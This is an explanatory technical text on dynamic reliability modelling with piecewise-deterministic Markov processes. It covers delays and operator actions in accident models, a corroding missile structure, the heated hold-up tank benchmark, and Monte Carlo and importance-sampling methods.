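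Some jumps change the process variables themselves. A crew may flush a hot tank with cold water so quickly that the model can treat the flush as instantaneous. Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, give an example from the internet. A computer sending data increases the amount in transit at a steady pace until the network loses a packet, then cuts that amount to a fraction of its value. Losses become more likely as the amount grows. The model needs only one process variable, a jump rate that rises with it, and a landing rule that reduces it, and has no configuration.

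### Adding a clock to the state

For a part that wears out, adding its age to the state restores the Markov property. The age increases by one hour per hour along the flow and returns to zero when someone replaces the part. Cleynen and colleagues call the result a time-augmented process.

Arismendi's example is the cooling unit of a server room. The unit switches on when the room reaches 15 °C and off when the room cools to 10 °C, and both switches are forced jumps. The unit's failure rate depends on how many hours it has run, so the state consists of the room temperature, the operating hours, and whether the unit is running, on standby or failed. The operating hours increase only while the unit runs.

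With Arismendi's coefficients and no heat from the servers, the unit ages faster when the air outside is warmer. At a constant 20 °C outside, it runs for 1.8 hours and stands by for 6.9 in each cycle, so it runs 21 per cent of the time. At 30 °C, it runs for 3.2 hours and stands by for 2.9, or 53 per cent of the time. After 1,000 hours, it has accumulated about 210 operating hours in the first case and 530 in the second. At 35 °C, it can no longer cool the room to 10 °C and never switches off. A model with a fixed failure rate per calendar hour would miss this effect of temperature. Arismendi also considers units that fail on standby as often as when running, or 80 per cent as often.

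Clocks can also produce events at fixed times. If a repair takes exactly eight hours, the clock starts at zero when the repair begins, and the boundary is at eight. In Arismendi's model of bridge maintenance, inspectors visit at set intervals and schedule a repair half a year, three years or eight years ahead, depending on the damage. The continuous variables in that model are all dates rather than physical quantities.

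Each clock adds a dimension to the state, which adds to the difficulty described in the previous section. A plant with ten ageing components needs up to ten clocks.

### How it differs from other random processes

A continuous-time Markov chain has configurations and constant transition rates but no process variables. It can describe a pump that fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour and returns to service at a rate of 0.1 per hour, but not a repair that always takes eight hours, because the time spent in any configuration has an exponential distribution, which is memoryless.

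A semi-Markov process can describe the eight-hour repair, since it allows any distribution for the time spent in a configuration. But its future depends only on the current configuration and the time since the last jump, so it cannot describe the warming tank with a ventilation fan. The probability that the backup pump fails before the shutdown is 0.33 if the fan stops when the tank is at 40 °C, and 0.21 if it stops at 60 °C. Just after the fan stops, the configuration and the time since the last jump are the same in both cases, so a semi-Markov process would give them the same probability.

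A piecewise-deterministic process carries the temperature across the jump, so it gets both numbers right. It cannot describe a temperature that turbulence makes fluctuate randomly at every instant, because its path between jumps is deterministic.

A diffusion can describe the turbulence, as in the power grid with fluctuating loads. But its paths are continuous, so it cannot represent a pump that switches instantly from running to stopped. The theories of diffusions and piecewise-deterministic processes therefore overlap little, although both have an expression for the rate at which the mean of h changes. The expression for a diffusion has second derivatives of h where Davis's has the jump term.

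Markov chains and semi-Markov processes are both special cases of Davis's class. Cleynen and colleagues argue that diffusion noise suits systems in which many small disturbances add up, but is wrong for systems whose uncertainty comes from rare events that depend on the state. Plant failures are rare events of this kind. A real plant may have both kinds of randomness, and then neither diffusions nor Davis's processes are enough by themselves.

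### Does the process exist, and is the equation for it well defined?

The step-by-step construction could break down if the jump rate were so high that the process jumped immediately, again and again. The theory rules this out by requiring the integral of the jump rate to be finite over some short period starting from each state.

Forced jumps can cause a subtler problem. Davis gives the example of a point that moves towards a wall at a constant speed. It reaches the wall after one unit of time and jumps back to half its original distance, then to a quarter, and so on. The jumps come at times 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on, so infinitely many happen before time 2, and the construction does not define the process beyond that time. Davis preferred to assume that this does not happen. An engineer who models a thermostat with its "on" and "off" setpoints at the same temperature would run into a similar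 difficulty.

With these cases excluded, the process exists and has the Markov property. The equation for the probabilities of its states must also allow for forced jumps, which the proof by Cocozza-Thivent and colleagues, described in the previous section, leaves out. Goudenège (2014), in *Numerical methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes with boundary*, adds a second unknown to the equation, the average number of times that paths hit each part of the boundary in each period. A separate term then moves probability from the boundary to the states where the forced jumps land. Goudenège proved that at most one pair of unknowns satisfies the equation, so a numerical method cannot converge to a second, false solution.

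One condition of the proof prevents forced jumps from landing ever closer to the boundary, which excludes Davis's wall. Another requires the time taken to reach the boundary to vary smoothly enough from one starting state to the next. Goudenège concedes that it is unclear how often this holds in practice, though one can often describe the same process with a different set of states. The paper also presents a numerical scheme and proves that it has a unique positive solution, but does not prove that the solution approaches the true probabilities as the grid becomes finer.

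The theory also simplifies computation. Since the path between jumps is fixed, the states just after each jump and the waiting times between jumps determine the whole path. These states and times form a Markov chain with one step per jump, and most methods for choosing the best time to act on a system work on this chain.

### A corroding structure and the best date to replace it

de Saporta, Dufour and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal stopping for the predictive maintenance of a structure subject to corrosion*, used the chain in a case that the aerospace company Astrium supplied. A small aluminium structure sits inside a ballistic missile, which spends time in a workshop, then on a submarine at sea, then on the submarine in dry dock, and then returns to the workshop. The order never changes, but the durations are random, with exponential distributions and averages of 2, 15 and 1 years.

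A coating protects the new structure for a random time with a Weibull distribution, the usual choice for parts that wear out. It lasts about 14 months on average, so in roughly four cases out of ten the missile leaves the workshop for the first time with some coating left. After that the metal corrodes. If it has been exposed for u hours during the present stay, it has lost

ρ × (u − η + η exp(−u/η))

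millimetres during that stay. Here ρ is the corrosion rate that the environment eventually reaches, and η is a transition period during which corrosion speeds up. The model draws a new ρ whenever the environment changes: between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ mm per hour in the workshop and dry dock, and between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ at sea. The transition period is 30,000 hours in the workshop and 200,000 at sea.

On average over the random durations and rates, the structure loses about 0.036 mm during an unprotected stay in the workshop and about 0.029 mm during a stay at sea, although the stay at sea lasts 7.5 times as long. It becomes unusable once it has lost 0.2 mm.

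In Davis's terms, the environment is the configuration, its changes are random jumps at a constant rate, and the 0.2 mm limit is a boundary. The process variables are the thickness lost, the remaining life of the coating, and the current corrosion rate. When the environment changes, the first two keep their values, but the corrosion rate jumps to a new random value, which the original form of probabilistic dynamics does not allow.

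However, these variables do not fully determine the path, because corrosion speeds up during a stay and so also depends on how long the stay has lasted. The calculation therefore starts from the state just after each change of environment and measures time from there, which amounts to adding the elapsed time as a variable.

The maintenance problem is to choose when to replace the structure, because replacing it too early wastes money and waiting until it has lost 0.2 mm of thickness is too late. De Saporta and colleagues assigned a reward to each thickness loss: 0.4 at 0.1 mm, 4 at 0.18 mm, 3 at 0.19 mm, and nothing at 0.2 mm. They worked backward from the 25th change of environment, by which time every simulated structure had passed the 0.2 mm limit. At each earlier change, they compared the expected reward of replacing the structure on each possible date with that of waiting until the next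 change.

To do this on a computer, they replaced the continuous range of states with a limited number of points, placing more of them where the process was more likely to be. The reward depends only on the thickness lost, which never decreases, so the best rule is to replace the structure when the loss reaches 0.18 mm, for a reward of 4. The algorithm did not use this knowledge, so its results can be checked against it. Its rule earned an average of 0.94 with 10 points per grid and 3.75 with 8,000. Replacing the structure within 0.0025 mm of the ideal loss earns at least 3.75.

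The rule is "replace the structure on this date unless the environment changes first", and a new date is set after each change. This suits a submarine, which cannot interrupt a patrol at short notice. In 100,000 simulated histories, the replacement date fell within 10 years in 3 per cent, within 20 years in 8 per cent, and within 60 years in 60 per cent. Astrium could use such figures to argue that a structure will probably need no replacement during a contract.

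The test favours the method in one respect, because the rule uses the complete state after each change, including the corrosion rate of the new environment and the remaining life of the coating. Inspectors measure only the thickness lost, from which they can infer how corrosive the last environment was but not the next one.

### The link to Markov decision processes

Replacing the structure once is an optimal stopping problem. If the crew can intervene repeatedly, this becomes an impulse control problem, in which a controller chooses when to intervene and which state each intervention moves the process to. Cleynen and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer patient. A blood marker stays at its normal level during remission and rises exponentially after a relapse, which occurs at a random time. Surgery returns the marker to normal at a fixed cost, while waiting costs more the higher the marker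 is. This suggests operating once the marker passes a threshold.

Their review connects such problems to Markov decision processes, a framework from the 1950s in which a decision-maker observes the state at each step and chooses an action, which has a cost. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. Davis's processes run in continuous time, but their chain of jumps lets them be treated as a sequence of steps. At each step the controller chooses a time for the next intervention, and the step ends at that time or at the next jump, whichever comes first.

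The connection is useful in practice because it helps with computation. Direct methods for impulse control require heavy computation, work only for processes with few variables, and assume that the controller knows the model exactly and always sees the whole state. For Markov decision processes, there are algorithms that learn good decisions from simulated runs, as well as extensions for noisy observations and unknown parameters. Davis's processes, in turn, describe a continuous-time system with a few parameters that a doctor or an engineer can interpret, where a Markov decision process might need a large table of transition probabilities.

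Even with this connection, control is still difficult when the controller cannot see when the jumps happen, as when a relapse begins between two blood tests. Existing methods for this case divide both time and the range of states into small pieces, and Cleynen and colleagues report that this limits the methods to very simple processes.

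## What if a transition is delayed or depends on the past?

In the equations so far, an event follows its cause at once, so the shutdown happens the instant the tank reaches 70 °C. The rate of a random transition depends on the present temperature and configuration, but not on how long the system has been in that configuration. In *Modeling PSA Problems*, Labeau and Izquierdo (2005) describe this lack of memory and the instant change in dynamics at a setpoint as limitations of the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation. PSA stands for probabilistic safety analysis, the calculation of accident probabilities for a plant.

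Real plants respond with a delay. A relief valve takes time to open, and a crew that hears an alarm has to read the instruments, agree on a cause and find the right procedure before acting.

### The time already spent in a configuration

Suppose that crews take an hour on average to respond to an alarm. A constant transition rate of 1 per hour gives the right average, but it makes the first instant after the alarm the most likely moment to act and implies that 28 per cent of crews respond within 20 minutes. If crews always spend 20 minutes checking the instruments first, a delay that engineers call a dead time, none of them responds that soon. The third part of *Probabilistic Reactor Dynamics* (Devooght and Smidts, 1992) extends the original equations to semi-Markov processes to account for dead times and for response times that do not follow an exponential distribution.

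In the semi-Markov version, the transition rate is λᵢ(x, s), where s is the time since the system entered configuration i. The process variables remain in the model, unlike in the plain semi-Markov process of the previous section. The integral form of the equation changes very little. The survival function along the flow becomes

exp(−∫₀ᵘ λᵢ(gᵢ(x′, v), v) dv),

where v is both the time along the path and the time in the configuration, since both start at zero when the system enters it.

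The table compares two hypothetical models of a crew, both with an average response time of 60 minutes. In the first, the crew responds at a constant rate from the start. In the second, the crew does not respond during a dead time of 20 minutes, then responds at a constant rate, taking 40 more minutes on average.

| Time since the alarm | Crew has not acted, constant rate | Crew has not acted, with dead time |
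|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 30 minutes | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 60 minutes | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 120 minutes | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The constant rate is too optimistic if the accident leaves the crew half an hour, and too pessimistic if it leaves two hours.

Sometimes the process variables already contain the missing information. If the alarm sounds at 60 °C and the tank always warms by 10 °C an hour, a temperature of 65 °C means the crew has had 30 minutes since the alarm, and a rate that depends on temperature can represent the dead time exactly. With the ventilation fan running, the tank warms at half the speed, so 65 °C means the crew has had an hour. If the fan may stop at any moment, the temperature no longer determines how much time has passed since the alarm, and the model needs s.

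A single clock for the whole configuration, however, can wrongly restart a delay. If the fan stops when the crew has been working for 25 minutes, the configuration changes and s returns to zero. The model then gives the crew a new dead time, although the crew has not restarted its work. A better model gives each pending event its own clock.

### From a condition to an event

Labeau and Izquierdo do this in their stimulus-driven theory. A stimulus is a condition that, once met, causes an event after a delay that may be random. The process has four steps:

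1. The system follows the flow of its present configuration until the condition for some stimulus holds, for example until the tank reaches 60 °C and the alarm sounds. This is the activation of the stimulus.
2. A delay runs from that moment, such as the crew's response time. Meanwhile the process variables continue along the same flow.
3. Other stimuli may be active at the same time, each with its own delay.
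4. The event with the shortest total time, activation plus delay, happens first and moves the system to a new configuration.

A stimulus that activates second can still cause the first event. Suppose valve A gets its signal at 60 °C and takes 25 minutes to open, and valve B gets its signal at 62 °C and takes 6 minutes. If the tank heats at 10 °C an hour, it reaches 62 °C 12 minutes after A's signal, so B opens at 18 minutes, before A. At 5 °C an hour, it reaches 62 °C after 24 minutes, so B would open at 30 minutes and A opens first. An event tree that lists the valves in the order of their setpoints gets the order wrong in the faster case. According to Jourdain and Labeau (2011), the stimulus-driven theory's contribution to probabilistic dynamics is this finer treatment of the competition between events to cause the next branch.

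### The equation for the incoming density

The unknown in the earlier integral equation was the rate at which probability leaves each configuration. With delays, it is easier to use the rate at which probability enters, the incoming density φ(x, i, t), because the entry state and time determine when each condition will hold.

Take a system that has just entered configuration j at x′. For each stimulus F, let a_F(τ) be the probability density that it activates after a time τ, and let d_F be the density of the delay that follows. The density of the total time u is

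c_F(u) = ∫₀ᵘ a_F(τ) d_F(u − τ) dτ,

which adds up every way of dividing u into a wait for activation and a delay. The delay may itself depend on the state at activation, as when a crew works more slowly in a crisis.

For F to cause the next event after a time u, its total time must be u and every other stimulus G must take longer. If the stimuli are independent once x′ and j are known, the density of this is

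q_F(u | x′, j) = c_F(u) × Π_{G≠F} [1 − ∫₀ᵘ c_G(v) dv].

The incoming density is then

φ(x, i, t) = φ₀(x, i, t) + Σⱼ Σ_F ∫₀ᵗ ds ∫ dx′ φ(x′, j, s) × q_F(t − s | x′, j) × r_F(j→i) × δ(x − gⱼ(x′, t − s)).

The term φ₀ puts the system in its starting state at time zero. Inside the integral, φ(x′, j, s) accounts for the histories that enter configuration j at x′ and time s, and q_F is the density for F causing the next event a time t − s after that entry. The factor r_F(j→i) is the probability that this event leads to configuration i. If a controller signals a valve that fails to open one time in a hundred, r_F is 0.99 for "valve open" and 0.01 for "valve stuck". The delta function places the system at the point the flow has reached by time t.

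The older theory is a special case. A random pump failure is a stimulus that activates at the pump's failure rate and has no delay. If every stimulus is of this type, q_F is the failure rate of F times the survival function for all the failures together, as in the earlier equation. An instant setpoint transition is a stimulus with a definite activation time and no delay.

In this form the equation still restarts every delay after a transition. To preserve the crew's 25 minutes when the fan stops, an analyst must add to the state a list of the active stimuli and the time since each one activated. The analyst must also decide what happens if a condition stops holding. If the tank cools below 60 °C and the alarm goes silent, the crew might abandon its response or complete it anyway.

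### Three events compete after the alarm

In the tank example, suppose the main pump has failed and the backup pump is still running when the alarm sounds at 60 °C. Three events may come next. The automatic shutdown happens at 70 °C, exactly one hour after the alarm. The crew may open an emergency cooling valve, with the response times given in the earlier table. The backup pump may fail, at a rate that starts at 0.16 per hour and doubles over that hour.

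| Next event | Crew with a constant rate | Crew with a dead time |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opens the valve | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Backup fails | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The shutdown has the same probability in both columns because both models have the same number of crews still working after exactly 60 minutes. The backup fails first more often with a dead time because no crew can help during the first 20 minutes.

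Programs that build event trees with timed branches usually allow only a few possible response times. Suppose an analyst divides the crews with a dead time into three equal groups, from fast to slow, and gives every crew in a group the same response time. If that time is the group's median, the probability that the backup fails first is 0.148, against the correct 0.149. If it is the group's slowest time, the probability is 0.175, and if it is the fastest, the probability is 0.126. Using the slowest time is the cautious choice, but it overstates the probability by about a sixth, which could decide whether a plant meets a safety target.

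### Random shocks

Some events also change the process variables abruptly. When a reactor core overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which collects in the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Hydrogen can burn in air at concentrations above about 4 per cent, unless steam makes up more than about half of the mixture. A burn lasts seconds and can raise the pressure sharply.

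A hydrogen burn fits the scheme of activation and delay. The stimulus activates when the mixture becomes flammable, and the delay lasts until something ignites it, such as a spark from electrical equipment. The burn is a shock, a jump in pressure and temperature whose size is random because some of the hydrogen may not burn.

To include shocks, we replace the delta function in the equation with w_F(x | y), the probability density that event F leaves the process variables at x if they were at y just before. For an ordinary transition, w_F is the delta function. w_F has the same role as the landing rule in Davis's processes. A shock can also make the pressure jump past a relief valve's setpoint without taking the values in between, so the model must treat the valve's stimulus as active if the system lands beyond the setpoint.

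The delay affects how severe the burn is, because hydrogen continues to accumulate. Suppose that its concentration rises from 4 to 12 per cent over eight hours and then stays there, that ignition sources appear at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and that the containment fails if a burn consumes more than 10 percentage points of hydrogen. Considering only the first burn:

| Assumption | Containment fails |
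|---|---|
| Ignition as soon as the mixture is flammable | 0 |
| Random delay, all the hydrogen burns | 0.050 |
| Random delay, a random share between half and all of it burns | 0.011 |

A model without a delay would show no danger. Crew actions can also activate the stimulus. Spraying water into the containment condenses steam and lowers the pressure, but if the gas mixture held too much steam to burn, the spray can make it flammable.

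### Making the problem computable

The full equation is hard to solve because every activation time and delay adds an integral. In a companion paper, Labeau and Izquierdo simplify it for level-2 safety analysis, which covers how an accident develops after core damage and whether the containment will hold. For such accidents, analysts mostly know the regions of the process variables in which a stimulus can activate and a probability for each region, but not a detailed rate at every point.

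The simplified theory therefore divides the process variables into cells based on those regions, and models transport from one cell to the next instead of the continuous path. For hydrogen, one boundary would lie where the mixture becomes flammable, and others might separate concentrations at which ignition is more or less likely. The delays remain in the model. The calculation then needs only as much detail about activation as the analysts have, but it treats two states in the same cell alike even when one is much closer to the next boundary.

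### Operators who make mistakes

Human actions are the main reason for delays in these models and are among the most frequent transitions. In *Time-Dependent Accident Sequences Including Human Actions*, Apostolakis and Chu (1984) judged that operators cause transitions during an accident much more often than systems that fail while running do. Operators may restore a lost function, omit a necessary action, or carry out a wrong one (an error of commission). Apostolakis and Chu applied their method, which tracks these transitions over time, to accidents like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators there cut back the emergency water because their instruments suggested that the cooling system was too full, while water was escaping through a valve stuck open.

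An error of this kind depends on the state of the plant, through the instruments. Devooght and Smidts therefore gave the crew its own states beside those of the reactor, which allows four types of transition:

| Transition | Example |
|---|---|
| The reactor changes by itself | A running pump fails |
| The crew changes by itself | The operators finish a diagnosis and choose a procedure |
| The reactor changes the crew | An alarm appears and the operators revise their diagnosis |
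| The crew changes the reactor | An operator closes the wrong valve |

Each type needs rates, but most methods for studying human error do not produce them. They typically estimate the probability that a crew has not acted by a certain time. Devooght and Smidts show how the estimates of existing methods correspond to the transition rates in their equations. For response times, inverting the survival formula gives the average rate over an interval as the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability of not having acted, divided by the interval's length. If half of crews have not acted after 10 minutes and a fifth have not acted after 20, the average rate is 0.069 per minute in the first ten minutes and 0.092 in the next ten.

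They presented their model as a general framework into which most existing models of human reliability fit. Even so, the calculated risk can be no better than the analyst's estimates. If those estimates come from calm training exercises, the model does not correct them for a real emergency.

Smidts (1992), in *Probabilistic Reactor Dynamics*, studied a small example in which a tank has two output valves that fail at random, and an operator has to keep its pressure between an upper and a lower limit, whatever state the system starts in. The model includes the tank, the instruments and the operator's behaviour, because the operator acts on what the instruments show. Smidts reported the probability of each state and the average time before the pressure goes outside these limits, and described a Monte Carlo algorithm.

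Later programs connect a simulated operator to a full plant simulator and recalculate the chance of error as conditions change. In *Analysis of PWR Station Blackout Sequence Using MELCOR*, Sandt, Cohn and colleagues studied a pressurised water reactor that loses electrical power while its operators follow severe accident guidelines. In their operator model, what the crew has already done affects what it may do next.

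### The cost of removing memory

An analyst can remove any dependence on the past by adding variables to the state, as with the clock for an ageing part. For a delay, the analyst adds the time since activation, and for an operator who remembers earlier actions, a record of those actions. If the state included everything that has happened so far, the Markov property would hold for any system. But such a model would be useless for prediction, because no two runs of the plant would ever share a state, so nothing learned from one would apply to another.

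Computation becomes a problem long before that point, because each clock enlarges the grid as much as another process variable would. Separate clocks for three stimuli, with 100 intervals each, make the grid a million times larger.

Replacing a delay with several successive stages, each with a constant rate, takes less computation. If a crew's response consists of three stages averaging 20 minutes each, the mean response time is still an hour, but only 8 per cent of crews respond within 20 minutes, compared with 28 per cent under a single constant rate. The model needs three configurations of the crew instead of one, but no clock. Some crews still act too early in the model, and a sharper dead time requires more stages.

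Extra variables also require more data. Suppose an analyst wants a pump's failure rate in ten bands of temperature and ten bands of running time. Ten failures in each of the 100 combinations, or 1,000 in total, would still leave a typical error of about a third of each rate's value. If pumps fail on average once in 100 hours, collecting that many failures takes 100,000 hours of operation, spread across all the combinations. The hottest combinations matter most in an accident, but operators try to avoid them, so there are few records of them.

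Analysts usually make up for missing data by assuming a formula. The rule that the backup pump's failure rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, for example, has only two numbers, which analysts can estimate from a few dozen failures. But they cannot tell from data collected at 30 °C whether the rule is wrong near 70 °C.

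## How are the probabilities simulated, and what does the heated tank show?

Researchers have tested many methods for computing these probabilities on one small invented system, the heated hold-up tank. Zhang, de Saporta and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Reliability by Using Simulink and Stateflow*, trace it to Aldemir, whose 1987 version modeled only the liquid level, and to Marseguerra and Zio, who added temperature in the mid-1990s. The tank has only three components, and its physical equations have exact solutions, which makes it easy to compare methods.

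### The tank and its equations

Two pumps bring in liquid at 15 °C, a valve lets liquid out, and a heat source warms the tank. The pumps and the valve each change the level by 1.5 metres an hour when on. At the start, pump 1 and the valve are on, pump 2 is off, the level is 7 metres and the temperature is 30.9 °C. Nothing changes until a unit fails.

A controller keeps the level between 6 and 8 metres:

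| Level | Pump 1 | Pump 2 | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 6 metres | On | On | Off |
| Rises to 8 metres | Off | Off | On |

Any unit may become permanently stuck on or off. The tank fails if the level falls to 4 metres (dry-out) or rises to 10 metres (overflow), or if the temperature reaches 100 °C (overheating).

Write h for the level, θ for the temperature, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the two pumps and the valve, with v = 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Then

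dh/dt = 1.5(v₁ + v₂ − v₃)

dθ/dt = [1.5(v₁ + v₂)(15 − θ) + 23.889] / h.

In the second equation, the first term is the cooling from the incoming liquid and 23.889 is the heating. Their sum is divided by h because a fuller tank changes temperature more slowly. The valve does not appear because the liquid it lets out is at the same temperature as the rest. With one pump running, the temperature settles at 30.9 °C. With neither running, it keeps rising, by 3 °C an hour at 8 metres and 6 °C an hour at 4 metres.

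At 20 °C the failure rates are 0.0022831 per hour for pump 1, 0.0028571 for pump 2 and 0.0015625 for the valve. At other temperatures, each is multiplied by the same factor:

a(θ) = [3.0295 exp(0.05756(θ − 20)) + 0.7578 exp(−0.2301(θ − 20))] / 3.7873.

The factor is 1 at 20 °C, 1.5 at the starting temperature, 4.5 at 50 °C, 25 at 80 °C and 80 at 100 °C.

The sources are somewhat unclear about whether each of these rates is a unit's total failure rate or the rate for each of the two ways it can fail, sticking on and sticking off. de Saporta and Zhang (2012), in *Predictive maintenance for the heated hold-up tank*, treat the rates as totals when they convert them into mean times to failure of 438, 350 and 640 hours at 20 °C. But their diagram applies the full rate to each way of failing, so a unit would fail at twice the listed rate and the mean times would be 219, 175 and 320 hours. The published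 results fit the diagram, so the calculations here follow it.

### Simulating a history

Zhang, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Dynamic Reliability*, simulate the tank as one of Davis's processes. Applied to the tank, the step-by-step construction of a path becomes a Monte Carlo calculation:

1. Start with pump 1 and the valve on, pump 2 off, the level at 7 metres and the temperature at 30.9 °C.
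2. For each unit that has not stuck, draw a random failure time from its survival function along the present path.
3. Calculate when the path would next reach a control level or a failure limit.
4. Go to the earliest of these times and update the level and temperature.
5. If a unit has failed, toss a coin to decide whether it sticks on or off. If the level has reached 6 or 8 metres, apply the control law. If the tank has failed, record how and when, and stop.
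6. Otherwise return to step 2, until the history reaches 1,000 hours.
7. Repeat the whole procedure many times. The share of histories that have overflowed by time t is the estimate of the overflow probability at t.

With the exact solutions, step 4 takes a single calculation, so time does not have to be divided into small intervals. Because the process has the Markov property, new random numbers can be drawn each time the simulation returns to step 2.

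Suppose the first random numbers are 0.50 for pump 1, 0.40 for pump 2 and 0.80 for the valve. At 30.9 °C, the survival functions fall to these values after 100, 106 and 47.1 hours, so the valve fails first. The coin toss selects "stuck off" as its failure mode.

Pump 1 is still running, so the level rises and reaches 8 metres 40 minutes later. If the new random numbers give later failure times for both pumps, the controller switches pump 1 off and signals the valve to open, but the valve is stuck. Nothing flows in or out, and the temperature rises by 3 °C an hour. It would reach 100 °C after 23.1 hours, at hour 70.9.

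The next random numbers are 0.30 for pump 1 and 0.60 for pump 2. Because the failure rates are now rising, the program has to find when each pump's accumulated hazard along the path reaches its required value, which is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, for pump 2. Pump 2 fails after 14.1 hours, when the liquid is at 73 °C. Pump 1 would have lasted until the liquid reached 91 °C.

The coin toss makes pump 2 stick on. Cool liquid flows in, the temperature falls to 65 °C, and the tank overflows at hour 63.2.

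If the failure rates had stayed at their 20 °C values, the same random numbers would have given a different failure. The valve would have stuck at hour 71.4, and pump 2 would have needed another 89 hours to fail. The tank would have overheated first, at hour 95.2.

### Results with and without the temperature effect

Zhang, Gonzalez and colleagues first ran a simplified tank, with no overheating and constant failure rates. They compared it with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur.

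| Hours | Overflow, simulation | Overflow, Petri net | Dry-out, simulation | Dry-out, Petri net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 400 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| 600 | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.097 | 0.096 |
| 800 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

One can check these figures by hand. The tank overflows once any two of these have happened: pump 1 has stuck on, pump 2 has stuck on, the valve has stuck off. It dries out only if both pumps stick off and the valve sticks on. The probability that a given unit has stuck in a given position by time t is

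q = ½[1 − exp(−2λt)],

so the dry-out probability is q₁q₂q₃ and the overflow probability is q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃. This ignores the hour or two that the level takes to reach its limit. At 1,000 hours the formulas give 0.118 and 0.486, the same as both programs. If each unit failed at the listed rate in total, they would give 0.084 and 0.408. At 200 hours the formula gives 0.203 for overflow, so the simulated 0.213 is probably slightly too high.

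The agreement is a good check on both programs, but the simplified tank does not need a dynamic method because only the final positions of the units matter. A fault tree with a "2 out of 3" connector gives the overflow probability.

With the temperature effect included, overheating becomes possible, and a valve that sticks off can cause it on its own, as nearly happened in the hand-worked history. The heat also makes the pumps fail faster. During the 23.1 hours of warming from 30.9 to 100 °C, a pump accumulates as much hazard as in 457 hours at 20 °C. If a pump sticks on in that time, the tank overflows instead of overheating.

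Once the valve has stuck off and the controller has switched off the pumps at 8 metres, the tank overheats only if neither pump sticks on before the temperature reaches 100 °C. The probability of this is 0.30 when failure rates rise with temperature and 0.89 when they are fixed at their 20 °C values. The temperature effect therefore makes overheating less likely and overflow more likely after this valve failure, even though it makes every component less reliable.

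For the full problem, Zhang, Gonzalez and colleagues used ten million histories as their reference and present the results as curves. They plotted these against earlier results from cell-to-cell mapping, the method of the next section. Their shorter runs, on a 2.2 GHz processor, had the following computing times and errors:

| Histories | Computing time | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 seconds | 1.75% |
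| 10,000 | 10 seconds | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 minute 37 seconds | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 16 minutes 37 seconds | 0.13% |

The time grows in proportion to the number of histories, as expected. The error should shrink by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase, but it barely changes between the first two rows. Probably each figure comes from a single run, and the shortest run happened to have a small error. The typical error with 1,000 histories is about 9 per cent for an event with a probability of 0.12.

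The physics of most real plants has no exact solution, so Zhang and colleagues, in their 2013 paper, recalculated the tank's level and temperature every 0.01 hours and determined at each step whether a unit failed. Their results approached the same reference, but 100,000 histories took about 23 hours on a laptop, or 2.4 hours on 12 processor cores. They report that the older program took 16 minutes for the same task, but the older paper gives that time for a million histories.

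They also applied the new program to the water level in a nuclear plant's steam generator, a problem with seven components and four process variables. Simulating one 18-month history took 10 to 20 seconds.

### Why plain simulation fails for rare events

An event that happens in 12 per cent of the tank's histories is easy to count, but failures in real plants are much rarer. The precision of a Monte Carlo estimate depends mostly on how many failures it contains. The typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of that number, so an error of 10 per cent takes about 100 failures. If the failure probability is 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, 100 failures require about 7.8 million histories. At 10 to 20 seconds each, these would occupy one processor for two and a half to five years.

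Simulating too few histories can also give a misleading estimate. Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2017), in *On the Optimal Importance Process for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process*, studied a room with three heaters that can fail and be repaired. The system fails if the temperature drops below zero. They estimated the probability of failure at 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ from 100 million histories. A separate run of a million histories gave 0.4 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to four failures, and its confidence interval did not contain the estimate from the larger run.

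### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates a more fragile version of the system and corrects for the change by weighting each failing history. The weight is the history's probability density in the real system divided by its density in the fragile one.

For example, a pump with a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour has a probability of 0.001 of failing within ten hours. If we simulate it with a rate of 0.1 per hour, it fails in 63 per cent of histories. A history in which it fails after t hours has the weight

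(0.0001/0.1) × exp((0.1 − 0.0001)t),

which ranges from 0.001 to 0.0027 and averages 0.00158. Multiplying by 0.63 recovers 0.001, with hundreds of failures in a run that would ordinarily contain about one.

In the best fragile system, every history fails and every weight equals the failure probability, so a single history would give the exact answer. Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues showed that each transition in this ideal system becomes more frequent in proportion to how much it raises the probability of eventual failure. But finding that probability from each state means solving the backward equation, which would make simulation unnecessary.

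They therefore replaced it with a rough guess, exp(αb²), where b is the number of failed heaters and α is a constant they set to about 0.915. With this value, the first heater fails 2.5 times as fast as in reality, the second 16 times and the third 97 times. Repairs become slower by similar factors. A second constant adjusts the chance that a heater fails when the controller tries to switch it on.

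To choose the constants, they simulated histories until 100 had failed, found the constants that made such failures most likely, and repeated the process. The three rounds needed 1,970, 126 and 127 histories, so about four in five histories ended in failure in the last two rounds. The search took about nine minutes.

With 1,000 histories, importance sampling gave an estimate of 1.28 × 10⁻⁵, with a typical error of 5 per cent. Plain simulation would have needed about 29 million histories, or about a week of computing, for the same precision. Importance sampling took 73 seconds after the search. Chraibi and colleagues estimate that it was about 7,000 times more efficient, allowing for the longer time each biased history takes to simulate.

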